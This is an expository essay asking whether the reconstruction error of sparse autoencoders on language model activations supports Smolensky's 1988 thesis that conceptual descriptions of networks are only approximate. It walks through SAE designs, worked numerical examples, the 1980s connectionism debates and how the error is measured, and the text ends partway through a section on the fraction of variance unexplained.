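# Does sparse autoencoder reconstruction error support Smolensky's approximation thesis?

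## Sparse autoencoders, symbols and the error left over

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network as a sum of a few directions, many of which people can label with a concept such as a city or a language. Researchers use SAEs to interpret language models. The sum rarely matches the state exactly, and a language model predicts text less well when the sum replaces it. Researchers call the part of the state that the sum misses "dark matter".

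In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) held that a neural network's intuitive processing generally has no complete, formal and precise description in terms of the concepts people consciously use for the task. This claim, the approximation thesis, gives a reason to expect a remainder of this kind. Whether dark matter is evidence for the thesis depends largely on whether the remainder comes from the network or from the tool people use to read it.

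### Activations, loss and neurons

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a list of numbers, often a few thousand long, called an activation vector. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The vector is therefore a running sum of everything the layers have added so far, which researchers call the residual stream. Shi, Li and colleagues note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), that a direction one layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it.

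After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token. Next-token cross-entropy, usually just called "the loss", is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A lower loss is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39.

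Reading a network neuron by neuron is difficult because a single neuron, meaning one hidden unit in a layer, can respond to unrelated inputs. In the small language model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Shi and colleagues work through a case with three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, measuring the vector along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative readings to zero gives the exact answer. If all three features are equally active, the directions cancel to zero, and no method can distinguish the result from an empty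 input. Superposition therefore works as long as few features are active at once, but the individual coordinates mean little by themselves.

Bricken and colleagues also found a reason for mixed neurons that does not need superposition. If the four-token model has a single on-off neuron that fires for only one token, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

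In 2026 several researchers argued again for using neurons as the units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. In October Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the famous mixed neurons of the image model InceptionV1. Later improvements in architecture made 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, with no change in model size or training data. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name John both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts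 at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases.

Neuron activations are the numbers that the network computes with, so a full list of them leaves nothing out. If every neuron also had a clean conceptual meaning, that list would describe the layer exactly and in concepts, which would count against Smolensky's approximation thesis. The evidence does not establish that every neuron has such a meaning. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how many neurons a model needs by keeping the most active ones on each token and setting the rest to zero. A short list of neurons also left an error: inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reports that keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of the network that the model had selected for the token raised the loss by 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons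 each of 23 open models needs to keep the increase within 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell with model size, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE looks for directions and ignores the boundaries between neurons. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the general form. Let x be an activation vector with d numbers. The encoder subtracts a bias vector b, multiplies by a matrix E with m rows, where m is much larger than d, adds a second bias c, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero:

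z = σ(E(x − b) + c)

The m numbers in z are the latents. The decoder multiplies them by a matrix D and adds b back:

Sae(x) = Dz + b

Each column of D is a direction in activation space, called an atom. The atoms together form the dictionary, and the number of atoms, m, is its width. Since most latents are zero, Sae(x) is b plus a weighted sum of a few atoms. L0 is the average number of active latents per input.

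Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following quantity small, averaged over a very large number of activation vectors:

‖x − Sae(x)‖² + S(z)

The left-hand term is the squared distance between the real vector and its reconstruction, and S(z) penalizes using too many latents. The training does not specify which concepts the latents should represent. Afterwards, people or other language models label a latent by inspecting the texts on which it is active.

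SAE designs differ mainly in σ and S. Bricken and colleagues used the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and a penalty on the total size of the latents. Training can lower this penalty by shrinking latents that ought to be large, which adds to the error. Two later designs avoid this shrinkage. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest results and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty and L0 equals k. A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own learned threshold, passes values above the threshold unchanged, and penalises only the number of active latents.

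Shi and colleagues describe several other variants. A Gated SAE separates the decision to activate a latent from the estimate of its size. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more than a simple one. In a Matryoshka SAE, the dictionary contains smaller dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activation on its own. End-to-end SAEs are trained with a penalty on changes in the model's output, whereas the other designs penalise distance from the activation. This difference matters here because squared distance gives weight to any direction in which activations vary a lot, even one that hardly affects what the model does.

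For every design the reconstruction error has the same definition:

error(x) = x − Sae(x)

Adding the error back to Sae(x) restores x exactly, so an SAE and its error together always describe x completely. The dispute is about the error, which has no labels.

### A worked example

Take activation vectors with three numbers and a dictionary of four atoms, each of length 1:

a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0, 1, 0), a₃ = (0, 0, 1), a₄ = (⅔, ⅔, ⅓)

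Set the biases to zero, let the encoder measure how far x extends along each atom, and use TopK with k = 1. For x = (4, 3, 1) the encoder gives 4, 3, 1 and 5. TopK keeps the 5 and discards the rest, so

Sae(x) = 5a₄ = (10/3, 10/3, 5/3)

error(x) = (4, 3, 1) − (10/3, 10/3, 5/3) = (2/3, −1/3, −2/3)

The squared length of the error is 4/9 + 1/9 + 4/9 = 1. The squared length of x is 16 + 9 + 1 = 26. The error's share is 1/26, or about 3.8 percent.

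The error is easy to remove in either of two ways. The sum 4a₁ + 3a₂ + a₃ equals x exactly, but it uses three latents to describe three numbers, so it is no shorter than the original. Alternatively, the researcher could add a fifth atom that points along x. One latent would then be enough, though the new atom might fit no other input and stand for no concept anyone has. The size of the error therefore depends partly on how many atoms and active latents the researcher allows.

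With real models, researchers divide the average squared error by the variance of the activations, which gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). They also replace x with Sae(x), run the remaining layers as usual, and measure how much the cross-entropy loss rises. The increase shows whether the model was using what the SAE missed. A large error in a direction that later layers ignore would raise the FVU but not the loss.

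How far the labelled atoms count as concepts is a separate question. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers discusses a dictionary of 34 million latents in which just over half of London's 32 boroughs seem to have their own latent. Chalmers finds this impressive but prefers the neutral word "feature", because some latents may correspond to whole propositions, to attitudes such as goals, or to properties of the system itself.

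### Symbols and patterns in the 1980s

The approximation thesis comes from a dispute over how to model the mind. In the symbolic tradition, a program for medical diagnosis might contain the line (IF FEVER THEN (HYPOTHESIZE INFECTION)), an example from Smolensky's *Connectionist AI, Symbolic AI, and the Brain* (1987). FEVER is a symbol for a concept that a doctor would use, and the program's rules operate directly on such symbols. Connectionists built networks of simple numerical units. In the networks that interested Smolensky, a concept was a pattern of activity over many units, each of which took part in many other patterns. One such network, described in his 1988 paper, turned English verbs into their past tense. It represented "go" as a large pattern over features as fine as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". The network's equations govern the individual units,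 but the whole pattern represents the word. Smolensky called the level of consciously used concepts the conceptual level and the level of units and connection strengths the subconceptual level.

Both sides knew that a computer can simulate a network and that a network can carry out a program, but they disagreed about which level has the exact laws. On the symbolic view, the conceptual level is exact and complete, and lower levels only implement it. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) defended this view in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, arguing that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. Smolensky compared the conceptual level to Newtonian mechanics and the level below it to quantum theory. Newtonian mechanics describes many phenomena well, but quantum theory describes them more accurately and is not an implementation of Newtonian mechanics.

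An SAE atom is a direction across many units, like a connectionist pattern, but it also carries a label, like a symbol. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) trace the assumption that an activation is a sum of such directions to Smolensky's work. They cite his 1990 definition, on which the vector for "A and B" equals the vector for A plus the vector for B. In an image network, they found that the vectors for an elephant and for a pink ball add up to roughly the vector for a picture of both.

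Nobody seems to have argued at length from SAE error to the approximation thesis. The nearest published argument is in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), by McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky. They approximated activation vectors with an equation that binds each element to a role, such as *cats* to the role of subject. Then they edited single bindings inside the open model GPT-OSS and checked whether its answers changed as a symbolic account predicts. The edits worked 90.3 percent of the time on average, and the researchers cite the failures as one reason to think that the network is approximately but not exactly symbolic. Their vocabulary is richer than an SAE's, since a plain sum of word concepts gives *cats chase dogs* and *dogs chase cats* the same vector. But they picked the roles by hand, and a poor choice of roles could cause some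 of the failures. Some SAE error may likewise come from the method rather than the network.

### The argument

1. SAE features are the best conceptual vocabulary available for a transformer's internal states. Neurons and role bindings are competitors, and some features may not be concepts at all. The test of this premise comes under "Whether a closer fit is still a description in concepts".
2. A description in that vocabulary leaves an error. The figures are under "Measuring the error and its effect on the model's loss", and "Whether larger dictionaries could remove the error" covers the chance that the error is temporary.
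3. The error matters to the model's behaviour. The evidence is the loss increase, which "Measuring the error and its effect on the model's loss" also covers.
4. Therefore a description of the network in concepts is only approximate. This step fails if a network that runs an exact symbolic program would leave the same kind of error, which is the subject of "Whether a network that runs a symbolic program would also leave an error". It also fails if the error comes from the SAE alone, and the evidence on that is under "Separating failures of the method from properties of the network". What "approximate" must mean for the conclusion to be Smolensky's depends on the exact wording of the thesis, under "What Smolensky claimed and what each rival view predicts".

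## What Smolensky claimed and what each rival view predicts

Whether an SAE's error supports the approximation thesis depends on what "approximate" means. On a loose reading, the thesis is that concepts never capture everything about a network. Almost everyone in the debate could accept that, including people whose views Smolensky rejected. In the 1988 article, Smolensky built a more specific thesis from three numbered hypotheses and defended it in a long response to critics, which the journal printed with the article.

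### Hypotheses 8a to 8c

The hypotheses concern what Smolensky called the intuitive processor, the part of a mind responsible for perception, practised movement, fluent speech and intuition in solving problems. In paraphrase, they are:

- 8a: The state of the intuitive processor is a list of numbers, one for each unit. A differential equation determines how the numbers change, and the connection strengths are the parameters of that equation.
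- 8b: The things in the processor that have the meaning of conscious concepts are patterns of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns.
- 8c: A complete, formal and precise description of the processor is generally tractable only at the subconceptual level.

The equation in 8a describes how units affect one another, so an analyst who wants laws for concepts has to derive from it how patterns affect one another. Smolensky expected most such derivations to succeed only approximately, which is why he claimed in 8c that there is no full description at the conceptual level.

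A conceptual description can fall short of this standard in three ways. It is incomplete if it covers only some aspects of the processing, informal if it is only qualitative, and imprecise if it holds only up to some approximation or idealization. A network for reasoning about rooms illustrates informal description. Researchers asked people to describe imagined rooms using 40 features, such as having a ceiling or containing a toilet, then built a network with one unit per feature and connections computed from the answers. When the researchers specified a room with a ceiling and an oven, the network settled on a room that also had a coffee cup and a coffee pot, but no fireplace or computer. The network behaves as though it had stored a description of a typical kitchen, but it has no unit for kitchens. Smolensky regarded talk of such stored descriptions as useful and perhaps only metaphorical.

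An SAE can fall short in all three ways. It usually covers one layer, its labels are short English phrases, and its sums miss part of the activation. Reconstruction error measures only the part that the sums miss. We can't tell from its size alone whether the description is incomplete or imprecise, because a dictionary leaves an error both when it lacks a concept and when it gives the concept a slightly wrong direction.

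8c is about which descriptions are tractable. Dietrich and Fields, in a commentary on the article, argued that if activity patterns correspond consistently to concepts, then a complete conceptual description must exist in principle. Smolensky answered that the issue was whether anyone could use the description to build models, make predictions and give explanations, not whether it existed in principle. A dictionary with a separate atom for every activation vector a model produces would have no error, but nobody could use it. The approximation thesis therefore concerns the error that remains in a description of usable size. An SAE's error at a stated width and L0 is at least the right type of measurement for testing it.

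The thesis exempts conscious rule following, as when a beginner solves a physics problem by applying memorized laws one at a time. Smolensky thought a network could do this by storing the sentence for each rule as an activity pattern and recalling the sentences in turn. Rules stated in concepts would approximate this process closely but intuition only crudely. A language model predicting ordinary prose seems closest to fluent speech, which Smolensky counted as intuitive. A model that writes out its working looks more like the beginner, but it still uses language fluently to read and write each step. The exemption therefore covers the sequence of steps at most, but researchers usually train SAEs on the activations for single tokens.

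Another commentator, the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, doubted that the intuitive processor has an exact description at any level, since even the equations of a connectionist network may describe a brain only roughly. This difficulty doesn't arise for transformers, because their subconceptual description is exact by construction. Any approximation must come from describing their weights and activations in terms of concepts. It can be in the description of a single state or in the laws that take one state to the next.

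### Approximate states: a cup with coffee

In 1984 Pylyshyn suggested finding a network's representation of coffee by subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee. Smolensky worked through the suggestion with an imagined set of features. For a cup with coffee, the active features are a brown liquid with a flat top, a brown liquid with curved sides and bottom, a brown liquid touching porcelain, a hot liquid, an upright container with a handle, and a burnt smell. Subtracting the pattern for the empty cup removes the container and leaves the other five features.

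The remaining pattern represents coffee as it is in a cup. Starting from a can, a tree or a man with coffee would give a different pattern each time. Smolensky held that these patterns are similar enough to play nearly the same role in processing that a single symbol COFFEE would play in a program. But there is no single pattern for coffee. The division into cup and coffee is also approximate, because the contact between liquid and porcelain belongs to the combination and to neither part alone.

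The example translates easily into SAE terms. Write the six features in the order given, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive. The state is

x = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1)

Suppose that the dictionary has an atom for cup along (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) and an atom for coffee along (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1), which leaves out porcelain because coffee in a can does not touch any. The closest sum of the two is (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1), so

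error(x) = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0)

The error is one sixth of the squared length of x, and all of it represents the contact between coffee and porcelain. It recurs whenever the two concepts occur together in this way, so it is not noise, and a later layer could use it.

A researcher could remove the error by adding an atom for "cup of coffee", which is an ordinary concept, so the description would still be in concepts. But other pairs of liquid and container might need their own atoms. With 100 liquids and 100 containers, there would be 200 atoms for the parts and up to 10,000 for the pairs. If interactions like this are common in a real model, a larger dictionary would reduce the error only slowly, since each added atom would fix only a few cases. The example does not show that they are common, because Smolensky invented its features. He also called the representation crude and noted that real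 features should lie below the level of concepts.

### Approximate processing: linear and nonlinear networks

Hypothesis 8c is mainly about processing. A description of each state can be exact even if the laws connecting the states are not. Smolensky noted that in a purely linear network, where each unit's activity is a weighted sum of the activities of the units that feed it, the laws for patterns are exact and have the same form as the laws for units.

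The proof is a change of coordinates. Let the columns of a matrix P be the patterns that stand for concepts, and let c list how strongly each pattern is present, so that the state is x = Pc. If the network turns x into Wx, and P has an inverse, then the strengths change from c to

P⁻¹WPc

This is again a set of weighted sums, but now each number belongs to a concept. *Harmonic Grammar* (Legendre, Miyata and Smolensky, 1990) compares the step to rotating the axes until they lie along the meaningful patterns.

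A two-unit example shows how this works and how nonlinearity breaks it. Suppose the pattern for concept A is (1, 1) and the pattern for concept B is (1, −1). At each step, a unit's new activity is twice its old activity plus the other unit's old activity. The pattern for A then becomes (3, 3), and the pattern for B stays (1, −1). The law "A triples and B stays the same" therefore describes the change exactly without referring to units.

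If the network also replaces negative activities with zero, as the ReLU function does, A alone still triples, but B alone becomes (1, 0), which is half of A plus half of B. The state with both concepts, (2, 0), becomes (4, 2), which is 3 of A and 1 of B. If the two concepts acted separately, it would become 3½ of A and ½ of B. B's effect therefore depends on whether A is present, and a correct law has to mention which units have fallen below zero. An analyst can still list every case for two units, but a layer with thousands of units has far too many combinations to list, so a law that covers every case is not tractable.

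In most of the networks that Smolensky considered, a unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, which is linear, and then applies a nonlinear function. Learning generally changes only the weights, which belong to the linear part. Smolensky therefore expected the laws for patterns to approximately resemble the laws for units. Transformers are further from linear than these networks because attention, which moves information between tokens, multiplies activations by one another. The change of coordinates also requires P to have an inverse, and an SAE dictionary does not have one if it has more atoms than the activation vector has entries. Many different weighted sums of atoms then give the same activation, so any laws for latents depend on how the encoder selects among them.

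Reconstruction error measures how well a dictionary describes states, and it is only indirect evidence about processing. In the two-unit network, a dictionary containing A and B describes every state perfectly before and after the step, so the error is zero. The simple law for the concepts still fails. An SAE with zero error would therefore not refute most of 8c. A large error supports the thesis more directly, because if the concepts miss part of the state and the next state depends on that part, no law stated in those concepts alone can be exact.

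The loss increase partly tests this dependence, because the later layers run on the reconstruction. But those layers still use the model's own weights, which nobody has replaced with rules over concepts. A small loss increase therefore shows that the concepts carry enough information for the rest of the network, but not whether the rest of the network follows conceptual laws.

### The circuit model and Ohm's law

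Smolensky's fullest example of approximate processing is a network that he and Riley built to answer questions about one simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance increases. One group of units represents whether the current, voltages and resistances rose, fell or stayed the same. Each unit in another group, called a knowledge atom (unrelated to the atoms of an SAE), stands for a combination of changes that the laws of circuits allow. No single unit contains Ohm's law (voltage equals current times resistance), but many knowledge atoms together cover the combinations that obey it. The designers built this knowledge in, so the network did not have to learn it.

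To answer a question, the network holds the given facts fixed and lets its other units change hundreds of times. It tends towards states with high harmony, a number that measures how well a state fits all the connections at once. Legendre and colleagues write it as

H(a) = Σ aᵢwᵢⱼaⱼ

where aᵢ is the activity of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between units i and j, and the sum runs over all pairs. A positive connection raises the harmony when both of its units are active. Each connection is a soft constraint, since the others can outweigh it.

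If the question has exactly one right answer and the network has unlimited time, it always reaches that answer, so its answers obey Ohm's law without exception. The parts of an answer settle in nearly the same order in which a symbolic program would deduce them. With too little time, the network makes mistakes. When the given facts contradict each other, it satisfies as many of the laws as it can and, as Smolensky described it, breaks Ohm's law only when it must.

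Every unit in this network has a readable label, so describing its states with those labels leaves no error. Ohm's law is approximate only as an account of how the network gets from the question to the answer. The example also suggests that a conceptual account should work well on clear, familiar problems and fail more under contradiction or time pressure, which is a more specific prediction than "concepts leave a remainder". Averaging the error over a large body of text would hide any such pattern.

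The computer scientist David Touretzky argued in a commentary on the article that some departures from a rule are too small to matter. His example was a thermostat that turns on a furnace whenever the temperature falls below a set value. When the switch closes, its contacts bounce, and the furnace flickers for a few milliseconds. The rule does not cover the flicker, but few people would conclude that thermostats have no rule. Touretzky said Smolensky's supporters needed to find larger departures in language, ones that symbolic theories could explain only with contorted rules. In 1988 they had no convincing evidence of this kind.

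Smolensky replied that one should write equations for the bouncing of the thermostat's switch, then derive from them that the rule holds approximately and how long it fails after each switch. This explains how a rule can be approximate and still useful, but it does not provide the evidence Touretzky asked for. SAE error could be such evidence if it had large effects on a model's output, but if it mattered as little as switch bounce, it would support only a version of the thesis that nobody disputes.

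### Implementation and refinement

Several critics, including Louise Antony and Joseph Levine in their commentary, thought that Smolensky had to choose between two positions. Either symbols play a real part in explaining thought and the network must implement a symbolic program, or they play no part and science can drop them. Smolensky answered that the levels can be related in a third way, which he called refinement.

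For Smolensky, a lower-level description implements a higher-level one if the higher-level description must be exactly true whenever the lower-level one is true. The standard example is a computer running Lisp. If the machine code runs correctly, every line of the Lisp program correctly describes what the computer does, and a programmer can ignore the machine code. In hypothesis 8c, Smolensky denied that networks relate to symbolic programs in this way. He accepted that his research programme would be defeated if connectionist models turned out to be mere implementations.

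A lower-level description refines a higher-level one if its laws imply that the higher-level laws hold approximately under stated conditions. Smolensky's example was again Newtonian mechanics, which assumes that bodies have definite positions and speeds and that events can be simultaneous for all observers. Quantum theory and relativity contradict these assumptions, so Newtonian mechanics is strictly false, but the newer theories explain why it works so well for large, slow bodies.

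The newer theories also predict how inaccurate Newtonian mechanics is. It gives a body of mass m and speed v a kinetic energy of ½mv². According to relativity, this is too low by less than one part in ten thousand at 1 percent of the speed of light, and by about 19 percent at half the speed of light. A physicist can therefore say in advance where the older theory is accurate enough to use.

Smolensky generalized the case into what he called the Principle of Approximate Explanation. Under this principle, if a lower-level theory logically implies that the laws of a higher-level theory hold approximately in a range of circumstances, then the higher-level theory gives legitimate, approximate explanations there. For most events in that range, these are also the only explanations available, because nobody can work through the lower-level equations. Smolensky used the coffee patterns to answer Antony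 and Levine. The patterns are not identical across contexts, but their resemblance helps explain what the network does, so constituents can help explain its behavior without being exact symbols.

The principle requires a derivation from the lower level, which is a demanding standard for SAEs because they are fit to examples. A low reconstruction error shows that sums of labelled directions come close to the activations in the sampled text, but it does not show from the weights why they come close or where they will stop doing so. SAE results can therefore be consistent with refinement without establishing it.

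Legendre and colleagues illustrate the same gap in linguistics. They restate Smolensky's view that higher-level descriptions will often be approximate, idealized or incomplete, and apply it to two classes of French intransitive verbs. The rules in their higher-level network are soft, so a sentence that breaks one loses some acceptability, but speakers may still accept it. The network correctly predicted the acceptability of all but 2 of 760 types of sentence. But they fitted the strengths of the rules to the data, and they only partly specified the lower-level network that the rules were supposed to follow from and did not simulate it. The result shows that a higher-level account can be very accurate, but it does not measure how closely that account matches a lower level.

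### The limits in which symbols become exact

Smolensky claimed that symbolic descriptions of networks become exact as the number of units or the strength of their connections grows without bound, as the time for settling or learning grows without bound, and as the overlap between stored vectors falls to zero. Newtonian mechanics similarly becomes exact as speeds approach zero and masses approach infinity. Smolensky named his position limitivism partly because it relies on such limits.

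The circuit model shows how strong connections turn soft constraints into hard ones. Its units are partly random, and the computational temperature T sets how random they are. After enough time at a fixed temperature, the probability of a state is proportional to exp(H/T), where H is the state's harmony. Suppose one state obeys Ohm's law with a harmony of 2, another breaks it with a harmony of 1, and the network can choose only between them. At T = 1, the network breaks the law about 27 percent of the time. If every connection becomes five times as strong, each harmony is multiplied by five, and the network breaks the law about 0.7 percent of the time. As the connections grow stronger still, the probability of breaking the law approaches zero, and "the network obeys Ohm's law" becomes exact in the limit.

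In superposition, features interfere because their directions overlap. Let u and v be two directions of length 1 with an inner product of 0.1, and let a state contain 1 unit of u and 3 of v. Measuring the state along u gives 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3, which is 30 percent too high. If the inner product were zero, the reading would be exact. Models whose features overlap less should therefore have more accurate conceptual descriptions, which is a testable prediction.

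Applying the list to transformers takes some care. A transformer runs a fixed number of layers for each token, so it has no settling time to extend, although researchers can train it for longer. They can also add more units, but the larger model may use them to represent more features, and then the overlap need not fall.

Smolensky's list of limits does not include the width of an SAE's dictionary, because the limits concern the network and a wider dictionary leaves the network unchanged. If the error falls as researchers add atoms, that is evidence about whether a better vocabulary exists. To test limitivism, researchers would have to compare models that differ in size, training time or overlap, using dictionaries of comparable quality. inneratom-ai's comparison of 23 open models varies network size, but it counts neurons and does not measure the error of a description in concepts.

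### The eliminativist objection

In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, another commentary on the 1988 article, the philosopher Stephen Stich thinks Smolensky understated the consequences of his own view. Stich takes 8c to mean that the real laws of thought, the ones without exceptions, exist only at the subconceptual level. It then follows that if connectionist models succeed widely, symbolic theories are false and the symbols they describe do not exist.

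The argument for falsity is that if quantum mechanics is right, then classical mechanics is wrong, however useful it may be. By the same reasoning, a symbolic theory that is only approximately correct is false.

The argument against the existence of symbols rests on the history of heat. In the late eighteenth century, Lavoisier explained heat by caloric, an elastic fluid that flows into bodies as they warm up. The theory made increasingly accurate predictions for decades. Then the kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of molecules, made better ones, and scientists concluded that caloric did not exist. *Connectionism and Eliminativism* groups caloric with witches, phlogiston and the luminiferous ether, which people stopped believing in once they had better explanations.

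Stich conceded that a false theory can still be about real things, as Ptolemy's theory was about the planets. Whether the things in an old theory exist depends on whether the new theory contains anything that one could identify with them, which Stich called a judgment call. In a symbolic model, a person who learns what an echidna is gains a new symbol, which the program can store, move and combine with others. In a network, Stich argued, learning the same thing adjusts weights everywhere, and afterwards there is typically no identifiable group of elements that refers to echidnas. Symbols would then turn out not to exist, like caloric, the fluid that heat was once thought to be.

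Smolensky accepted the argument that the higher-level theory, taken literally, is false if the lower-level theory is right. But he denied that it therefore loses its place in science, and thought that Stich had drawn the wrong lesson from the history of heat. Scientists abandoned caloric fluid but kept thermodynamics, the higher-level theory of heat. The theory of molecular motion explained why the laws of thermodynamics hold and made them more accurate. Smolensky expected symbols to survive in a similar way, as abstract, approximate regularities in patterns of activity rather than as hard, stable objects. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* contains a related reply: quantum physics does not vindicate our everyday picture of objects, but it does not follow that there are no tables or chairs.

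Defenders of a later, moderate form of eliminativism argue that Smolensky's position already commits him to both of Stich's conclusions, which leaves only the future of higher-level theories in dispute. They expect cognitive science to gradually replace symbolic higher-level theories with non-symbolic ones, while Smolensky expected symbolic theories to keep a role.

Stich's case against symbols depends on a network containing nothing to identify them with, but an SAE finds separate directions that respond to particular places, languages and topics. McCoy and colleagues edited one binding in a model and often got the change in its answer that a symbolic account predicts. Both results make the comparison with caloric less convincing than it was in 1988, though neither shows that the directions behave as freely movable symbols in general. SAEs could also support the moderate eliminativist. If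 the atoms that best explain a model's behaviour matched no concept that people use, researchers would have a successful higher-level vocabulary that was not conceptual.

### Smolensky's later position

In *Symbolic functions from neural computation*, Smolensky (2012) accepts that cognition consists of functions whose inputs and outputs are structures of symbols, a claim he notes most connectionists reject. But he denies that the mind computes those functions by manipulating symbols step by step.

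One of Smolensky's examples is a function on trees of symbols. The input tree has the shape of a passive sentence, with a patient, an auxiliary, a verb, the word "by" and an agent. The output contains only the verb, the agent and the patient, in that order. A symbolic program could compute this function in nine steps, with three to extract the verb, three to extract the agent, one to extract the patient and two to assemble the result. Smolensky's network multiplies the vector for the input by a single matrix to get the vector for the output. It computes the symbolic function exactly without carrying out any of the nine steps.

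Smolensky's treatment of states also changed. In the 1988 coffee example, part of the pattern belongs to neither constituent. In the 2012 account, the vector for a structure is exactly the sum of the vectors for its parts, each bound to its role. A network that computes by gradual settling can still pass through states that don't correspond to any symbolic structure, so Smolensky adds a separate process that pulls the final state towards one that does.

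The surviving version of the thesis is therefore a claim about processing, that no algorithm over symbols describes how the network gets from input to output. Smolensky states this more strongly than he did in 1988, writing that if his account is right, the algorithms traditional artificial intelligence looked for do not exist. The claim about states is weaker, since inputs and finished outputs can have exact descriptions. SAE error is measured on states, so it provides less evidence about this version of the thesis. It is still relevant to the 1988 version and to the view of McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, that language models are only approximately symbolic.

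### What each view predicts about the error

In his response to his critics, Smolensky sorts the positions by how accurate they take symbolic accounts to be. Eliminativists regard these accounts as folklore, and limitivists regard them as approximately correct. Revisionists expect connectionist research to improve them until they are exactly correct, and implementationalists think they already are. None of these positions included a prediction about SAEs, so the predictions below are inferences.

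Implementationalists should expect the right symbols, once found, to account for everything that affects behaviour. Some remainder could persist, as electrical noise does in a digital computer, but the program would not depend on it. An SAE with the wrong dictionary could still leave a large error on a network that implements symbols, so a large error refutes implementationalism only if the dictionary is good.

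Revisionists can explain errors that do affect behaviour by saying that the vocabulary is unfinished. The philosopher William Bechtel suggested something close to this in a commentary, proposing that 8c applies to the symbolic theories of the day but not to improved ones that might come from research on networks. An SAE dictionary could be an early version of an improved vocabulary. Revisionists should then expect the error to disappear as the dictionary improves, while the network stays the same.

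Limitivists should expect the error to shrink as the vocabulary improves, but not to disappear while the description remains usable. They should also expect the error to have identifiable sources, such as interactions between concepts, changes of meaning with context, and overlap between directions. Above all, they should expect the error to fall as the network itself approaches Smolensky's limits. Eliminativists have no reason to expect this, because they hold that conceptual descriptions do not systematically approximate anything.

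If the error has structure and affects behaviour, that would thus be evidence mainly against the implementationalist view, and only if the dictionary is good. It would not distinguish between the revisionist, limitivist and eliminativist views. The effect of a better vocabulary distinguishes between the revisionist and limitivist views, and the effect of changing the network distinguishes between the limitivist and eliminativist views.

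| View | Does the error have structure? | Does it affect behaviour? | Does it vanish with a better vocabulary? | Does it shrink in Smolensky's limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminativist | Yes, but the structure is not conceptual | Yes, widely | Not with a conceptual vocabulary; perhaps with another kind | No reason to expect it |
| Limitivist | Yes, from interactions, context and overlap | Yes, most of all in unusual conditions | It shrinks, but some remains at any usable size | Yes, towards zero |
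| Revisionist | Yes, from concepts that the vocabulary lacks | Yes, until the revision is complete | Yes | It need not; a better vocabulary is enough |
| Implementationalist | Only traces of how the hardware encodes the symbols | No, once the vocabulary is right | Yes, apart from a harmless remainder | No; the description is already exact |

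## Measuring the error and its effect on the model's loss

Implementationalists should expect the error to be harmless once the dictionary is right. Researchers measure the size of the error and its effect on the loss in several ways, and the same SAE can look almost perfect on one measure and poor on another.

### The fraction of variance unexplained

FVU compares an SAE with a very crude reconstruction, which is to guess the average activation x̄ every time:

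FVU = E‖x − Sae(x)‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

E means the average over many tokens. FVU is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one that is no better than always guessing the average activation. Many papers report 1 − FVU instead and call it variance explained.

Width, L0 and layer all affect the FVU. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained dictionaries on the outputs of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks that contain a transformer's neurons, in all 36 layers of the open model Qwen3-8B-Base. Doubling the width lowered the FVU by about 11 percent of its value, and doubling L0 lowered it by about 9 percent. The layer mattered much more. With 10 active latents for every layer, the FVU was between 5 and 12 percent in the first few layers, above 40 percent in layers 15 to 19, and under 4 percent in the last layer. The early layers may be easier to reconstruct because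 they are still close to the input word, and the last layer because it is close to the predicted word.

Normalising activations can also change the FVU. For *Gemma Scope*, a release of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) divided all activations by one fixed number before training. This does not affect the FVU because the number cancels. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) rescaled each activation vector to length 1. This does change the FVU, because tokens with long activation vectors no longer count for more than the others.

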